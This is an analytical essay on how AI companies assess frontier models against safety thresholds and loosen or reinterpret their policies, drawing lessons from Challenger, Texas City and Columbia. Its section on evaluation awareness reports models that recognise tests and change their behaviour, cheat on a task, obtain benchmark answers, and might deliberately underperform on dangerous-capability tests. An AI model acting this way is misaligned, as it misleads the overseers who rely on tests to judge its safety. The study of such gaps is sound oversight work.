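A test can no longer rule out an ability once models reach its maximum score. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was one of its capability thresholds. It decided that the model couldn't, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

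Opus 4.6 had maxed out most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Researchers who use a model every day are well placed to judge whether it could do a junior colleague's job, and their judgment is probably more informative than any multiple-choice test. But the sample was small, everyone in it worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders can't repeat a staff survey as they could a test. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a further complaint from the policy researcher Peter Wildeford that Anthropic, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it.

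Anthropic had already, sensibly, promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard that would apply above the threshold, so its compliance wouldn't depend on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. A mistake about the threshold now does less damage, but somebody still has to judge the risk of sabotage, which the report on Opus 4.6 put at "very low but not negligible".

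A later version of the threshold included a number, but the same difficulty returned. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold if AI is plausibly making the company's overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

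METR read the private version and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold (METR, 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's separate estimate of the speed-up in October was also about 2. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

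These measurements are too rough to show whether the true figure is above or below 2, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on who has the burden of proof. An estimate of 1.97 counts as crossing it if Anthropic has to rule out a doubling, but not if somebody has to show that progress has doubled. In November, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment, thinks the company already has.

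Biology has a similar problem, but without a numerical threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that participants using Claude Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached its higher threshold for biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. A year earlier, Reed and colleagues had found that all three reports they compared also omitted this information.

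### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives a reason to doubt that. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5.

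Recognition can improve a score even if the model's behaviour in use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 9 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises half the tests, its measured rate is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%

If the next model behaves identically but recognises nine tests in ten, its measured rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%

The company would report that misbehaviour had fallen by almost two-thirds, but users who never seemed like testers would still encounter it 9 percent of the time.

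To correct for this, assessors need to know how much recognition changes the model's behaviour. cheema complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect, not even whether it makes the model look better or worse. Outside evidence suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task where it often cheated. Its cheating rate dropped from 34 to 7 percent when peralice told it at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous model's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls this work, which took a few days and covered a single task, very tentative.

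Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results a lot if the stated purpose was right and worsened them a lot if it was wrong. This may fit with the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

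Tests of ability can also give misleading results. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a test of web research and got hold of its answers, which would make it look more able than it was. It would be far more serious if a model recognised a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately did badly, because evaluators would underestimate its abilities.

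Developers have two main ways to measure how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. They can compare its behavior in tests with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, or they can suppress its internal signs of recognition and test it again. Anthropic tried the second method on Opus 4.6, and the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, according to a system card passage quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic thought the model might be less safe in real use than in tests, or that checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it spots misuse in any setting. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, a good score mainly shows how the model behaves in tests.

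### Reports that come after the release

The argument that a model is safe should be complete before the company decides to release the model, but the public version of the argument has sometimes appeared later or not at all.

| Model | Release | Public safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | about three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | same day; alignment section amended on 9 September |
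| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | same day |

OpenAI's recent reports have therefore come out on time, but other evidence still comes out late. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, after the model's system card, and METR published its view that Anthropic's models from July had plausibly crossed a threshold on 5 November.

A late report can be harmless, because staff may have finished the assessment before the release and then needed time to edit it and remove sensitive details. It is worrying if executives had already decided to release the model and somebody then wrote the report to support that decision.

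This has happened in older industries. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and the contractor left about 40 percent of the hazards open. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, has warned that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that this is a general weakness of safety cases.

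AI companies are exposed to the same temptation. If a company has announced a release date and never said which score would be too high, the author of its report can describe almost any result as acceptable without writing anything false. That doesn't show that any company has done this. Internal records could, and investigators would want to know:

- whether executives approved the release before they had the results
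- whether staff chose the safe score before or after seeing the model's score
- whether the conclusion stayed the same between drafts while the evidence got worse
- whether reports with bad news tend to come out later than reports with good news

In an ordinary publication delay, the signed assessment would be older than the release, and the published version would reach the same conclusion from the same data. STREAM recommends that companies disclose some of this, including how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

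Some public evidence counts against the darker explanation. OpenAI held back Astra in August 2026 because of its test results. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cyber tests. Both companies changed position in response to unwelcome evidence, although Anthropic still released its models. For any single release, a company could answer much of the question by publishing, with its report, the dates when testing ended, staff signed the assessment, and executives approved the release.

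## Waivers, reinterpreted rules and revised thresholds

A correct assessment can still change nothing if the company sets aside the rule that the result should trigger. Suppose a framework requires extra monitoring before the release of any model that solves at least 50 of 100 simulated break-ins. Model A solves 58, and the monitoring would take three months to build. To avoid the delay, managers could exempt Model A on the grounds that the danger is small. They could also decide that the rule was meant only for well-defended networks, where Model A solved far fewer, or raise the threshold to 60.

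A waiver, reinterpretation or revised threshold may be justified, since some exceptions are harmless, some rules are badly worded, and a threshold set two years ago may be too low. But people tend to notice a rule's faults when it starts to constrain them, which is also when they are least able to judge it fairly.

### The seals on Challenger's boosters

Each of the Space Shuttle's boosters was assembled from segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers assumed that the gas would never damage the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, the gas burned 0.053 inch into one ring, which was 0.28 inch thick.

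Engineers studied the damage and decided the joint would still hold. In 1982, after tests showed that the second ring might not seal if the first failed, NASA stopped counting it as a reliable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 it waived the requirement for this joint.

When the damage came back in 1984, engineers calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inch had still sealed. NASA treated this 0.005-inch margin as a reason to keep flying. In April 1985, a ring in a similar joint at the nozzle lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the calculated maximum. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint in July, a formal bar on flying until managers have dealt with a problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The presidential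 commission on the accident found that NASA's top launch managers had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

Cold made the danger worse because it stiffened the rubber rings, so they filled gaps more slowly. In January 1985, a Shuttle flew with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), and soot got past the first ring in two of them. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA that this could happen again and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable".

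On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people from Thiokol and NASA discussed Challenger's seals by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which they had flown, and the forecast for the next morning's launch was much colder. NASA's Mulloy objected that they were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend launching. The joint that failed the next morning was at about 28°F (−2°C). Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

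The engineers had stronger evidence than they showed. They compared only the flights with damaged rings, and because one of those had flown at 75°F, the damage seemed to have little to do with temperature. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

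7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of these decisions for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. NASA's procedures allowed waivers, and staff had analysed the damage and documented their reasons for accepting it.

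Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. A group sees something the design didn't allow for, acknowledges and studies the extra risk, accepts it and flies. A safe flight then becomes evidence for the next decision, and the group judges new damage against the damage it already accepted.

Feynman attacked this logic in his appendix to the commission's report. When gas burned a ring a third of the way to the point of failure, NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings weren't designed to burn at all, so the damage was evidence of a problem rather than of spare strength.

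The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation the night before the launch, at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. That explains the telephone conference better than Vaughan's theory does, since several engineers plainly hadn't got used to the danger. Her theory better explains the four years before it. It is also a warning to AI companies, because NASA kept good records of its exceptions and still drifted into danger.

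### The refinery at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City drifted from its safety standards with much less paperwork. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for about three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge covered only about the bottom nine feet. The liquid overflowed into an old vent system, a drum with a stack open to the air, and poured out of the top of the stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

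The US Chemical Safety Board's final report, from 2007, found that most of the unit's start-ups in the previous five years had also involved high liquid levels in the tower. Operators were used to filling it above the level in the written procedure, because too little liquid could damage a furnace. BP didn't investigate those start-ups as near misses. NASA required a signed waiver, but operators at Texas City departed from the written procedure without anyone changing it.

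The vent system was still in use despite a rule meant to eliminate it. Amoco, which owned the refinery before it merged with BP, had a safety standard that called for replacing such stacks with safer equipment, such as a flare that burns the vapour, whenever it made a major modification. When it made such a modification in 1997, it instead installed a similar drum and stack. Federal inspectors had cited a similar system as unsafe in 1992, then withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. BP engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. Flammable material had escaped from the stack in eight serious incidents before the explosion.

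A flare wouldn't have stopped anyone from overfilling the tower. The board also blamed a faulty alarm, tired operators and the trailers full of contractors near the unit. Still, the company had several chances to apply its own standard before the accident, and each time it chose a cheaper option.

### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. It keeps the old versions online with a log of changes, so outsiders can check its record more easily than those of most other developers.

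| Version | What became looser | What became stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | no more fixed tests, fixed computing budget for elicitation or sixfold safety margin; wider exception for reckless rivals | a threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | a threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
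| 2.2, May 2025 | a security standard covers fewer insiders | nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | no commitment to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry | regular risk reports; public safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | the research threshold means doubled AI progress, not doubled productivity | Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2, April 2026 | nothing | a larger role for its oversight trust in outside reviews |
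| 3.3, May 2026 | the higher weapons threshold requires more ability | the same threshold requires less harm |
| 3.4, July 2026 | a narrower research threshold; fewer staff sure to see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something |

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a certain level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that version 2.0 widened the exception to apply whenever any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

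Version 2.0 also replaced several numbers with judgment. Anthropic explained that specific test methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say how large the safety margin should be. Both points are fair, but the change also removed numbers that outsiders could have checked.

The change of 14 May 2025 was only a footnote, but it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to the security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against employees working for the most sophisticated states, and Anthropic now extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that few employees could steal the model. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because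 an insider who put the weights on the internet would also give a great many people an unguarded model.

The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations include security strong enough to resist theft by most state-backed attackers. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has a clear lead. If all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it also promises to match them and to delay until it does. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful.

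Anthropic hasn't lowered its existing protections, but the rewrite removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, which was close to taking effect. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case showing how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. The rewrite kept only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of research. The immediate loss was small because Anthropic had already published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, but the company no longer has to make such a case when a model crosses the lower threshold.

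Later revisions are harder to classify. In version 3.0, the higher weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has been harder to meet in one way, because a model must replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need, and easier in another, because the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19's.

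In July, Anthropic revised its policy so that the research threshold would not count as crossed if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration. The next month, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the company's rate of progress. It is unclear from the policy's text whether the earlier wording would have led to a different answer. The July revision also changed who gets unredacted risk reports. All staff with regular clearance used to receive them, but the policy now guarantees them only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth.

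The panel behind the July 2026 AI Safety Index criticized companies in general, not just Anthropic, for loosening their promises to pause.

### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an obvious interest in its reputation. Even so, his argument is the best available explanation of how a safety rule can do harm.

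He thinks some of the old rules worked. The requirement to resist jailbreaks forced many teams with other priorities to cooperate on filters, exemptions for trusted customers and deals with partner companies. He doubts that Anthropic's models would have become as resistant to jailbreaks without it. He thinks the requirement worked because the target was hard but achievable.

Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the security requirements for those models in that time, which meant protecting the weights from state attackers, without pausing for years or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore had reason to spend their time on whether a model had really crossed a threshold. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes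 Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but he expected the pressure to grow.

He also came to doubt that there is a clear threshold for danger. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. It still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work. A company that paused at the first sign of doubt would have to persuade everyone else with evidence its own staff did not find convincing.

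That weakens the case for pausing alone. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity to overtake it. Anthropic would look alarmist and lose influence, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He compares the situation to a race in which the leader is the most credible person to propose a draw. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he can't define those circumstances well enough to promise one in advance.

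On this view, risk reports should be more honest than the old system, because a company can admit that a model is dangerous without triggering a rule it considers unreasonable. GovAI was critical of the rewrite at first but became more favourable for a similar reason. Its researchers, Williams and Freund, thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small.

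### What the critics reply

Many critics object less to the new policy than to how people at Anthropic had described the old one. Some say employees repeatedly told them that it bound the company to pause, and that people chose jobs and political strategies on that basis. Karnofsky answers that he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal, that the original proposal allowed for exceptions, and that he has seen few specific examples of anyone relying on a promise. But a promise does little to constrain the company's leaders if they can rewrite it whenever they think keeping it would be a mistake.

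Another objection is to the idea that a careful company has to stay at the front. Whether a company is careful depends on what it does, so one that matches the pace of reckless rivals is just another fast developer, whatever its intentions. Anthropic can reply that it also does safety research and argues for regulation, and that it would do both less effectively if it were behind. Its political work is then part of the justification for keeping pace, and GovAI's researchers thought that work fell short of what Anthropic's argument required.

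They also pointed out that a pause could have been a credible signal of danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. Karnofsky disagrees about how outsiders would react to a pause, and nobody has tested either view.

The evidence so far for his prediction about honesty is mixed. Anthropic has since raised its published estimate of the risk from misalignment, which is the kind of candour he hoped for. But it didn't publish how close its August estimate for automated research was to a doubling, and METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Dropping the pause doesn't seem to have ended arguments about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

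### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

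The clause rests on a sound idea, that stopping criminals from using OpenAI's model may achieve little if they can already get the same help from an unguarded one. But this holds only if the two models are about equally capable and equally easy to get. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50 (both figures are invented). OpenAI could let its rate fall to 60 and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through 40 times as many attempts as before. The condition about overall risk would be the only obstacle, and OpenAI would decide whether it was met.

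The announcement requirement is the most useful part, because a company that followed it would have to announce even its first waiver publicly. At NASA, senior managers didn't know about six consecutive waivers.

The same revision removed a category for unknown dangers. The online commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that the category was meant to prepare for dangers before anyone could name them, whereas OpenAI would now revise the framework once they became known. OpenAI also dropped its "low" and "medium" risk levels, saying they had not affected how it carried out the work.

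### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also reinterpret a rule without changing its text. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. For the first time for a release, it treated the model's cyber abilities as "high", because it couldn't rule that out. For models at that level, the framework's main table requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment".

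OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of the model for five months, but only after the fact. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm in the way a report on such safeguards would need to show. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

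OpenAI answered that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

The phrase does appear in the table's risk column. A model that could both hack and work alone for long periods might disable the systems that monitor it. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards address that risk and are unnecessary without it. But the requirements column contains no such condition. In a second table, the entry on long-range autonomy lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" when a model is high in any tracked category. The Midas Project's reading is closer to the rule's wording, though OpenAI's fits its purpose.

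The evidence is a bigger problem for OpenAI than the grammar. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgment. It therefore used two standards for the same model, assuming the model had the dangerous hacking ability because OpenAI couldn't rule it out, but lacked long-range autonomy because the model hadn't demonstrated it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks alone.

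OpenAI published its clarification in the report that accompanied the release. Even if the wording was unclear, the company could have settled the meaning before it had a model that depended on the answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said of the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

No penalty or ruling over the release appears to be public. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the incident involving Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

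Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's evidence, describes two similar cases:

- Google's framework calls for new tests after a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, and its score on one benchmark was 84.6 percent, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on that older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.
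- xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. A later model scored 49 percent.

The Google case depends on an inference about which model was running. The xAI case is clearer, because the company set a numerical threshold and within a week found a reason to ignore it.

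A company may also face no legal consequences for reinterpreting or revising its policy if it has written a separate document for regulators. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a thinner Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, so abandoning the promise to pause in its better-known policy didn't breach the law. OpenAI also has a separate legal document, and a regulator would find it hardest to enforce the parts of the Preparedness Framework that go beyond that document.

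### Telling learning from erosion

A framework that never changed would also be a bad sign, since it would mean nobody had learned anything. Three questions help to distinguish improvement from weakening. Was the rule about to restrict the company when the company changed it? What new evidence prompted the change? Do the company's changes ever make a rule stricter?

| Change | Was the rule about to bind? | Evidence for the change | Direction |
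|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's seal waivers, 1985 | yes, on every flight | earlier flights had survived | looser |
| Anthropic on insiders, May 2025 | yes, eight days later | reasoning about likely attackers | looser |
| Anthropic on pausing, February 2026 | probably within two years | experience with the old rules; rivals' behaviour | looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | yes, at release | substitute tests and expert judgment | looser |
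| OpenAI's safeguards, August 2026 | yes | a security incident; Astra's test results | stricter |

The timing of a revision doesn't by itself show that a company is evading its rules, as the last row shows. OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a model with critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework when Astra approached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also extended its monitoring, at considerable cost, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Pausing one run is less than halting development, but the pause makes it hard to argue that OpenAI was evading the rule.

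Evidence for changing a safeguard matters most when it concerns the danger itself. Finding that an attack is harder than expected is a reason to relax the safeguard against it. If the safeguard would take three years, the developer may need to reconsider the plan, and possibly the deadline, but the danger is as large as before. Much of Karnofsky's argument concerns this kind of practical difficulty. He may be right that Anthropic shouldn't pause alone, but that doesn't show that the risk is lower than the old policy assumed.

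Counting stricter and looser changes is less reliable, because a company can add five reporting duties and remove the one rule that would have stopped a release. Anthropic has made both kinds of change, and a reader still has to decide how much a risk report matters compared with a promise to pause.

Companies could also apply a looser rule only from the next model on. For the current model, the company would either follow the old rule or sign a public exception explaining what the old rule required and why the company wasn't following it. Model A would then get its monitoring three months late, and the threshold of 60 would first apply to Model B.

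## Who checks the assessment and who can stop a release

If managers raise Model A's threshold from 50 to 60 to save three months, it matters who else finds out and what they can do about it. A reviewer may have some of these four powers without the others: to see the evidence, to disagree in public, to delay the release until somebody answers a question, and to stop it against the executives' wishes.

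Seeing the evidence, disagreeing in public, delaying a release and stopping it are separate powers, and a reviewer may have one without the others. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement can see the evidence but may be unable to disagree publicly or delay the release, while a columnist can disagree publicly without having seen any of the evidence. A safety committee that can delay a release for a week can't necessarily stop it, because executives may hear its objections and release the model anyway.

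### Three companies' rules

The table draws on Anthropic's July 2026 policy, Google's 2026 framework, and OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has since begun to rewrite.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the evidence | chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board, trust, at least 200 employees; sometimes outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group and senior leaders; the board's safety committee can demand reports | an internal "governance function"; no guaranteed access for outsiders |
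| Disagree in public | outside reviewers, except on confidential details; staff with safety concerns | no guaranteed right for outsiders | no guaranteed right for outsiders |
| Delay a release | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust if the case leans on rivals' risks | chief executive or a delegate; the board | the governance function |
| Stop a release | as for delay | chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | the governance function |

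Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what to do with the models it covers. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The same officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports of violations.

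In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of any risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor their superiors can have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose success depends entirely on working with AI companies.

Anthropic has to arrange an outside review if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is over the automated research threshold and the public version omits something important. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed that threshold doesn't meet the first condition. Even a required review can come too late to affect the decision, since reviewers may receive the report a week after the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days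 to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate reports and give the board quarterly updates. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but telling the public is optional. California's SB 53 separately protects employees who manage catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel.

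At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on terms that included allowing the board's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release. The committee's power to stop a release is clearer than the power Anthropic's policy gives its trust, although there seems to be no public case of the committee overruling the executives.

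Google's rules are the least clear about who decides. Its February 2025 framework named some internal councils that might approve a plan, but the current version does not name the function that makes the decision.

### An overruled objection at NASA

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA move several decisions from the managers who ran the Shuttle to an independent technical authority. Those managers had been able to grant waivers to avoid delays in their own program. The new authority would set engineering requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body able to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

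NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to give second opinions. In 2005 it made its chief engineer responsible for technical requirements, working through senior engineers who didn't answer to the Shuttle programme. NASA soon moved much of this authority to its field centres. Engineers could still reach top management without going through programme managers, but the arrangement was arguably less independent than the board had wanted.

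The new system had a real test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both refused to recommend launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off one part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the space station until a rescue, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. The two objectors accepted this and didn't appeal. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

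A safe landing doesn't prove Griffin right, since shuttles also landed safely before Challenger despite their flawed seals. But Griffin had heard the objection before he made his decision, and the public knew about it before the launch. In 1986, NASA's top launch managers didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. AI companies could easily make objections public too, by publishing any formal dissent with the system card.

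### What BP's auditors checked

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. According to the policy, the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," much as audits of BP's refineries did.

After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel to examine safety at its five US refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the panel, which reported in January 2007. The Baker Panel found that BP's audits mainly checked whether each refinery met its legal obligations and had the required management systems. BP didn't seem to use the audits to find out whether those systems worked.

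The panel was also concerned about how heavily BP relied on its own staff as auditors and about some auditors' qualifications. BP sometimes failed to promptly fix problems that audits found, and the same deficiency could turn up in the next audit. Falling personal injury rates reassured senior managers, but those rates mostly reflect slips and falls, and they can fall while a refinery's risk of an explosion rises.

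The Baker Panel wasn't asked to find the cause of the explosion, and it couldn't show how many accidents better audits would have prevented. It is still a useful example because BP paid for the panel and got a harsh report anyway. The panel's members were prominent, the Chemical Safety Board had publicly called for it, and everyone expected the results to be published. It matters who pays a reviewer, but also whether the company can suppress the report.

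The panel recommended that BP's board appoint an independent monitor for at least five years, and BP gave the role to one of the panel's members. The AI equivalent would be a reviewer who returns each year to check whether the company fixed the problems the last review found.

### Regulators who must say yes

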